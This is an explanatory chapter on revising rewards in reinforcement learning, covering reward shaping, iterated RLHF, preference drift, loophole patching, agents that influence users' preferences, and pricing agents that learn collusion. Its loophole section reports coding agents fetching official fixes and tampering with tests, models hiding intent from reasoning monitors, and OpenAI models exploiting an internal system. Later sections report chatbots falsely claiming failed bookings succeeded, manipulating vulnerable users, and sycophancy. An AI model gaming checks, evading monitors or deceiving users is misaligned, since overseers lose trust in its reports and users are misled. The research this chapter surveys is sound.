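The mildest revision, reward shaping, gives the agent extra reward for signs of progress so that it learns faster when the main reward is rare. But a poorly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behavior. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a seemingly sensible bonus and learned to ride in a loop, collecting it repeatedly.

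Potential-based shaping prevents such loops. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which can be a rough estimate of how promising the state is, and adds this term to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a path from s₀ to s_T, the discounted terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if the path never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then the term for the final state shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

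Suppose the invented courier agent has γ = 0.9, and the potential is 0 at the depot and 10 at a busy square. Going to the square adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Going back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore adds nothing. A plain bonus of 9 for each arrival at the square would instead reward the courier for going back and forth all day.

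*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that are not potential-based, meaning that they do not equal the discounted change in some function of the state. The paper also proves that, without further knowledge of the MDP, a designer cannot guarantee that any other kind of bonus will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

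The guarantee can fail in practice if a shift ends wherever the courier happens to be, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish and the agent has a reason to finish at the square. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every shift removes that reason. Designers can revise the hints during training, because the guarantee extends to potentials that change over time. But one method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials can alter the best policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when the guarantees hold with replay buffers and reward normalisation. A buffer can break them if it stores bonuses from an old potential beside bonuses from a new one, since the two don't cancel. Storing the original rewards and recalculating the bonuses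 avoids this.

Shaping only helps the agent reach the existing goal. If customers now want something else, the designers need to revise the reward in a way that changes the best policy.

### Reweighting goals the agent already tracks

Sometimes people want the same things as before but in different proportions. The agent can then adjust immediately if it has stored what it expects to happen separately from how much each outcome is worth. Suppose the courier firm's reward is a weighted sum of two features, fast deliveries and deliveries within the promised time slot. For each action, the agent learns the successor features ψ, which are the discounted future totals of each feature if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. It learns them with the same kind of update as Q-values, using the features in place of the reward. Given the weights w,

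Q = ψ · w

which means multiplying each expected total by its weight and adding the results.

| Action | ψ (fast, on time) | Q with weights (1, 0.5) | Q with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | (1, 4) | 3 | 5 |

When the firm raises the weight on punctuality from 0.5 to 1, the agent switches from A to B without making any new deliveries. The two actions tie at a weight of 2/3, so the firm can tell in advance how far it can raise the weight before the agent switches.

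This method is limited because ψ describes what happens under a policy the agent learned for the old reward. If the values are accurate, choosing the action with the highest new Q in every state does at least as well as the old policy, but it may fall well short of the best policy. For example, couriers who never learned to group orders by time slot have no stored ψ that includes the benefits of grouping. The recomputed values are therefore a good starting point for further learning. They don't help with a goal that nobody measured, such as courier safety. They also go out of date when the transitions change, because a closed bridge, for example, changes the expected totals.

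### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Revising a reward model learned from human judgments takes new judgments, because such a model usually has no short list of weights to adjust. The common approach is to repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback in rounds. In each round, people compare the latest policy's answers, and the policy then trains against a new reward model.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A model with 7 billion parameters took the place of the human judges.

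After one round, the judge's score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). After four rounds, the score stayed above zero even at large distances for policies that had restarted from the original model in each round. The gains flattened after the third round, and every version still over-optimised slightly.

Results depended heavily on what the designers carried over between rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging several small reward models did no better than using the latest one, although combining models worked better when they were larger. Starting each round from the latest policy worked worst. The policy's average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round because it could not recover from over-optimising in the second. Restarting from a blend of earlier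 policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

Part of the improvement probably comes from more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. The first round was also a weak baseline. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and the first round used fewer than that. But versions that kept the amount of data constant also improved considerably over the first round, so judgments on the policy's newer outputs appear to help even without more data.

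### When the judges change their minds

The simulated judge in these experiments never changed its preferences, so old comparisons stayed correct and pooling them was safe. Real preferences drift as people get new information, social attitudes change or different people do the judging. A standard method treats the resulting contradictions between old and new comparisons as random noise and gives both equal weight.

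*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The adapted method discounts old comparisons, as an agent can discount old rewards, by multiplying each comparison's loss by λ for every time step of its age.

Suppose the hypothetical firm has equal numbers of comparisons from each of 100 weeks, and customers changed their minds 20 weeks ago. Without discounting, the comparisons that reflect current preferences receive only 20% of the total weight. With λ = 0.95, they receive about 65%, so they outweigh the older comparisons.

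Son and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They simulated sudden drift by switching partway through to a different reward model for labelling the data, and gradual drift by moving step by step from one reward model to another, or from one country's survey answers to another's.

| Kind of drift | Result compared with the standard method |
|---|---|
| Sudden, recent and affecting most labels | Up to 20 points more accurate |
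| Gradual, between two reward models | Over 10 points more accurate |
| Gradual, between two countries' opinions | Above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% |
| None | About the same |

Adding the time step of each comparison to the prompt made no meaningful difference. Accuracy here means the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, so these results don't show that people would prefer what it writes. In one set of experiments with sudden drift, Son and colleagues also calculated λ from the date of the change, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

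Drift makes data less useful even with the right λ. When the total drift is fixed, the paper's theoretical bound on the loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root in standard results without drift. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

A designer can decide whether to pool or discount old comparisons by asking current customers to judge a random sample of the old pairs again. If people normally agree with their own earlier choices 90% of the time, 200 pairs are enough to show clearly that agreement has dropped to 70%. High agreement supports pooling, and low agreement supports discounting or buying new labels. Neither choice settles whether the agent caused the change in preferences, a question covered in the next section.

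### Closing a loophole

A simpler revision is to block a loophole once it is found, but agents may then look for another way to exploit it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (February 2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an example. The team's agents learned to fix bugs in real software projects and earned reward when their fixes passed the tests. Because the bugs were old, a project's history could contain the official fix. The team removed the links and labels that led to it, but later in training the agents tried to reconnect to the public copy of the project or to download its history with other commands.

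The team blocked any command that combined a link to a project's public page with a network tool, and told the agent why. It didn't cut off the internet entirely because that would also have stopped legitimate work, such as installing software. After inspecting runs by hand, the team reported that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, June 2026) reports that fixing the environment in advance was not enough, because improving agents kept finding shortcuts that were difficult to anticipate. One of the team's models looked up existing solutions in 4.3% of training runs. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Runs that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, so the earlier fixes had apparently stopped tampering from helping runs pass, but looking up answers still helped.

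The team then added a monitor that searches each run's commands, file edits and network traffic for suspicious patterns and penalises matches. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines new runs and adds any new tricks to the list of patterns. The table shows averages over three sets of bug-fixing tasks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
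| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, even though honest passes rose by half. A designer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the repair had damaged the model. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result. Any trick it misses counts as an honest pass, so the true improvement could be smaller. A check by people or a different monitor would help settle this.

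It also matters whether the monitor checks the model's reasoning or its actions. Rogero warns that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it keeps hacking. Qwen's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to hack during coding training even when their instructions prohibited it, though the prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking. The models' reasoning often described the hack as a way of preventing hacks, which is another reason to monitor actions.

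*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its agents copied solutions from project histories, leftover build files and duplicate source folders, so the developers deleted all three. They also restored the original test files before scoring, so tampering with those files could not affect the score even when nobody detected it.

In other cases, replacing the reward works better than patching it. When Qwen's models built web pages for a judge that saw only code and screenshots, they learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. The models did better on test tasks with a new judge that operated the page in a browser, and the code stopped growing.

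Closing a loophole doesn't undo what the agent learned by exploiting it. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, until it crashed in July 2026. OpenAI withdrew the models' administrator access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Wolf and colleagues' finding that over-optimised policies rarely recover also suggests this, although it comes from much smaller models. After closing a serious loophole, it may be safer to return to a version of the agent from before the exploit began to earn reward.

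### Predicting which loophole comes next

A designer who has listed many possible loopholes needs to know which to close first. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer a way to calculate this before training. They studied language models that learn mathematics by having another language model judge their answers. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

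An exploit can spread only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore score each one by its exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the exploit, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Their product is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

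Suppose the hypothetical courier agent makes 10,000 decisions in each training step. In 0.1% of them, it marks an order as delivered before it arrives, and the log accepts 90% of these entries, for an exposure of 9 false entries per step. In 0.5% of decisions, it splits one order into two, and the log accepts 40% of these, for an exposure of 20. The firm should fix the splitting first, even though the log rejects a larger share of those entries.

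Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 36 main runs against seven judges. Exploitation became established in 12 of them. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, whereas the judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploit in 6 and the policy's habits alone in 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one of three.

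All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives a successful answer more credit when the others fail. A rewarded exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. This may help explain why Thaman's models hacked more on harder versions of the same tasks.

Four further runs each blocked one exploit, and the prediction was right in three of them. In the two runs that blocked the exploit that had previously come first, another took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps in a 300-step run. The designer should therefore recalculate the exposures after every repair.

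The evidence is partly artificial. The untrained model almost never used these exploits, producing only 19 in about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. They made up about a quarter of that data in the main runs. In six more runs with under 4%, exposure still predicted the right exploit every time. These results come from one small model, mathematics problems and 14 known exploits. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and another that the judge accepts more often can displace it later. A designer also cannot calculate the exposure of a loophole that nobody has thought of.

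### Rewards that outlive their removal

A flawed reward can leave traces in later models even after developers repair it completely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) examines why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to other answers to the same problem. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the rate per response was about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. Nobody had asked for the goblins, and each mention was harmless, so ordinary tests did not detect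 the problem.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit, because developers reused model-written answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning. Many examples in GPT-5.5's training data contained the words, but OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of the model without those examples to measure their effect.

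OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool.

A courier firm could make the same mistake with more serious consequences. Its old agent might have learned to mark orders as delivered too early. A new agent that learns from the old one's logs can then pick up the same behaviour, even if the reward has since been corrected. If the firm labelled every record with the version of the reward in use at the time, it could find and remove the affected data.

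## Limiting the agent's influence over its own objective

When designers change the reward, they know the date, so the firm can label its records with the version in use. The firm has no such date when the agent itself changes what people want or how they rate its work. This can happen wherever there is an influence incentive, meaning that the highest-scoring policy changes the preferences or feedback that determine its score. The hypothetical courier agent would have this incentive if its reward came from customer ratings.

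### A model of people who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines the dynamic-reward MDP as (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. Each θ in Θ is a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ is the person's reward function in cognitive state θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

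In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his original views.

| | Reward for exposing Bob | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

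Suppose the agent maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment. It loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, because his tastes have changed. Over H steps, constant exposure earns 100(H − 1) − 100, and doing nothing earns 10H. The totals are 0 and 20 after two steps, but 100 and 30 after three, so constant exposure earns more whenever the horizon is at least three steps. If the agent has no fixed horizon and instead discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, constant exposure earns more whenever γ is above 0.55.

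Whether this outcome is bad depends on which of Bob's preferences we use to judge it. Three exposures are worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones, so no policy is best by both. Adding θ to the state would help the agent predict how his preferences will change, but someone must still decide which ones count.

Saying that Bob ends up better off because he gains more than he loses assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. If the original Bob could rate exposure at −10,000 to prevent the change, the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and nothing in the model would stop the escalation.

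### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

The paper compares eight objectives, partly by testing them on two further examples. In the first, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one, and his AI assistant can push him into becoming one. In the second, a recommender can show clickbait, which attracts more engagement now but makes users trust the recommender less later.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
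|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, those the person has at that step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end, for every step | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start, for every step | Resists later changes of mind, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Ignores any improvement in preferences that the system brings about, and still makes Derek a poet |
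| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Shows clickbait, and rules out useful long-term plans |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice, and can still push the person away from that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

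ParetoUD stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every possible set of preferences. Among the qualifying policies, the agent must choose one that it cannot improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another.

Existing systems resemble some of these objectives. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to real-time reward, because each click is counted when it happens. Standard training on human feedback is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

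### Why a shorter horizon or frozen preferences are not enough

An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead does not try to influence Bob, because the gains would come after its horizon ends. It also never learns forms of influence that take longer than that. However, clickbait brings immediate reward, and a short-horizon agent ignores the later loss of trust. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

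Lengthening the horizon brings back the incentive to influence Bob. The paper proves this for a model with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it by some fixed margin, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal under real-time reward. A system that could both convert Bob and show clickbait might have no safe horizon.

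Freezing the initial preferences can produce lock-in, even though it seems to remove the agent's reason to change them. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the designers recorded his preferences, the agent would keep showing them to him and would draw him back if he lost interest. Recording his preferences again later might not help, since by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

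Frozen preferences can give the agent a reason to change the person. Derek's initial preferences favour a life of poetry, so the agent pushes him into it and keeps him there. He then rates that life at −10 per step, while the agent still counts it as a success.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD for the opposite fault. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so they expect it to recommend inaction in many real situations. They would instead let the agent influence people within limits. One limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict the agent may cause among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person, looking back at the end, would object to the whole course of events.

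Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because he approves of his conversion once it has happened. Other limits would have to protect him, and Kanwal and Tran also want influence to stay free of manipulation and grounded in accurate beliefs. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and a designer would still have to measure each kind of conflict and decide how much of each to tolerate.

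*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, where the effect of alignment also depends on who influences whom and how much people differ.

### When the agent chooses how to learn its reward

An agent can also shift its objective by choosing whom to ask, without changing anyone's mind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. The answer "banker" leads to a reward of 10 and "doctor" to a reward of 1, because becoming a banker is easier.

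The same rule for learning can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each picks a career independently, with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
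| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change which reward function it should expect to learn. The child in the last row can choose to be a banker by asking the mother. If asking her also cost 1 point whichever career was right, the child would still ask her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would score higher under either career's reward function.

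A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, μ is a possible environment and R is a reward function. The equation means that the environment determines what the reward should be, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. When the parents always agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. But if they answer independently, they sometimes disagree, and the right career then depends on whom the child asked rather than on any fact about the environment.

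Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why making the learning process unriggable is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

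Their remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They give the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago has nothing to gain by tampering. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. Under the remedy, it maximises the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about its reward.

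To test the remedy, Armstrong and colleagues placed a Q-learning agent on a small grid with the father one square away and the mother two. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave the two careers equal weight. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct career. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times.

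| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Reward it expected | Its true reward | True reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asked the father because he was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
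| The same answer, either career | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying because the agent avoided asking the parents. It could predict that both would say "doctor", but the answer would bind it only if it asked. In the first row it made the opposite mistake and walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict.

The remedy did better partly because the experiment defined the correct career using the same default policy as the remedy. The remedy also requires the agent to work out what people would have said without it, which is easy on a grid but hard in a city. Like the natural-shifts objective, it ignores anything people learn through the agent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem for any firm that revises its reward during training.

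The invented courier firm could still use part of the idea. If the agent chose which customers received the survey that sets its reward, it could favour those who are easiest to please. Drawing the sample at random from every address in the city, including those the agent rarely serves, would prevent it from choosing who rates it. The agent could still change what those customers expect.

### Evidence from simulated users

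In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. Users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting them toward those preferences. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement, while a myopic one considered only the user's next choice.

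Another version of the long-term recommender also earned reward for choices that users would have valued under their initial preferences or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
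|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added rewards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gained 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its choices had no value under users' initial preferences. The myopic recommender also shifted preferences, though less. The gains in the last row are unsurprising, since training rewarded those scores directly. The more useful result is that engagement in that row was about 8% lower than with the myopic recommender.

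A real firm can't observe users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with a model of users learned from simulated logs. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's combined score, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. They chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and noted that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

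Language models have learned similar behaviour from simulated approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For instance, the model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

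They also tested a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show this behaviour. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

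A short horizon did not prevent the manipulation, which occurred in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Mixing in safety examples also had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them, which was harder to detect.

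The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played the users, and the designers chose settings in which harmful answers earned the best ratings. The results therefore show what behavior training can produce when such users exist, but provide little evidence of how common those users are.

### Evidence from people using real systems

Field experiments show that online platforms change people. Kanwal and Tran describe one with 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering the news feed shifted the emotions users expressed. In another, people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment shows that training selected these effects because they earned reward.

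In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training Meta's chatbot on real users' approval. Users can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

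A small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases. Under strong optimisation, the model began to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. This is reward hacking in a live product, but the experiment did not measure whether the users themselves changed.

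*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with production chatbots. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and to skip it after a useful clarifying question. The developers concluded that predicted approval was unsuitable as a direct reward and kept it only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Such behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a term that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines more narrowly as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt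 reveals it.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI released the changes at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

It is clearer why the checks failed. The new model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win, so it was a poor check on that training. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

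In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help where users come to dislike flattery, as they do with clickbait, but it could make matters worse where they come to depend on flattery, because a longer horizon also rewards the agent for changing its users.

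Later evidence from another company suggests that users' approval is still an unreliable guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

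In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward built on these ratings could therefore favour risky conversations. The study is observational and mostly measures the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues did find a few signs of actual harm, such as users who sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it. They add that the high ratings could also reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

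### When influence is the purpose

Preventing all influence would defeat the purpose of some systems. A tutor should change what a student finds interesting, and a therapist may help a patient stop wanting something harmful. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable" and cite moral education and anti-smoking campaigns as cases where societies shape preferences on purpose.

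*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes the same point with a different story that uses Bob's numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the first nudge at −100 and, once she has more energy, each later one at +100. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, although others would leave her in peace. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no general formula applied to the rewards can treat them differently. The designer has to judge which changes are acceptable.

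Sharma and colleagues suggest one basis for that judgment, which is whether people still see their situation accurately and act on their own values. They don't count changed behaviour, deference or even a lost skill as harmful in itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting a satellite navigator isn't harmed if both conditions still hold. By this test Bob is worse off because his beliefs have become less accurate, but Diana may not be.

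The invented courier firm might want customers to accept wider delivery slots so that couriers can make fewer trips. It could tell them this, offer a discount and count how many accept, rather than leave the agent to learn that patient customers give better ratings. It could also check for unplanned influence by asking new customers to rate the same service. Suppose approval among long-standing customers rose from 70% to 80% while delivery times stayed the same, and approval among new customers was still 70%. Lower expectations would then be a more likely explanation than better service, unless dissatisfied customers had left.

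## Setting prices and trading among other learning agents

Competitors, like customers, react to what an agent does. If the invented courier firm lets its agent set delivery fees, the agent's profit also depends on what rival firms charge, and those firms may use learning agents too. A fee of $9 that brought in plenty of orders last month will bring in fewer once a rival's agent has learned to charge $8.

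In each seller's MDP, the rewards and transitions depend on the other sellers' policies, so they change whenever another seller learns. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, concludes that studying each algorithm alone is not enough, because its environment consists of other algorithms. Adding the rival's last fee to the state solves only part of the problem, since the way the rival responds to fees also changes. The usual theory of changing environments doesn't help much either, because it assumes that the variation budget grows more slowly than the number of steps. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, point out that this may not hold where sellers keep reacting to one another.

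### When the right reward for the firm harms its customers

An agent that maximises profit may be doing exactly what the firm's owners want, so it isn't necessarily hacking its reward. But that reward doesn't protect customers, who normally rely on competition to make high prices unprofitable for each seller.

Suppose the invented firm has one rival, and each firm's daily orders, in hundreds, equal 12 minus its own fee plus half the rival's fee. The table shows profits in hundreds of dollars, with costs left out.

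| Firm's fee | Rival's fee | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $8 | 64 | 64 |
| $9 | $12 | 81 | 54 |
| $12 | $12 | 72 | 72 |

At $8 each, neither firm can gain by changing its fee alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and $8 is the competitive price here. At $12 each, the monopoly price, the two firms together earn as much as possible, while customers pay 50% more and place 25% fewer orders. But either firm could then earn 81 instead of 72 by cutting its fee to $9. Researchers studying algorithmic collusion ask whether learning agents can reach prices above the competitive level without any agreement, and what keeps them from undercutting each other afterward.

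### Two sellers that learned to charge high prices

The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt it and describe its set-up in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Two Q-learning sellers repeatedly choose among 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each seller sees only its own profit and the two prices from the previous period. The 225 possible price pairs are the states, and each seller's table holds 3,375 values, one for each combination of state and price choice. The learning rate is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95, and random exploration fades to zero.

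Prices settled well above the competitive level. In the sessions that Calvano and colleagues used for one later test, profits had risen about 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Two sellers who picked prices at random from the allowed range would already get about halfway, because the lowest allowed price was barely below the competitive one.

The result became famous because of a test of how the trained sellers reacted to undercutting. Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The other seller then cut its price as well, and over the following periods both returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, in which retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. High prices maintained by the threat of retaliation look much more like those of a cartel than prices that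 merely happen to be high.

### Whether the sellers really punish price cuts

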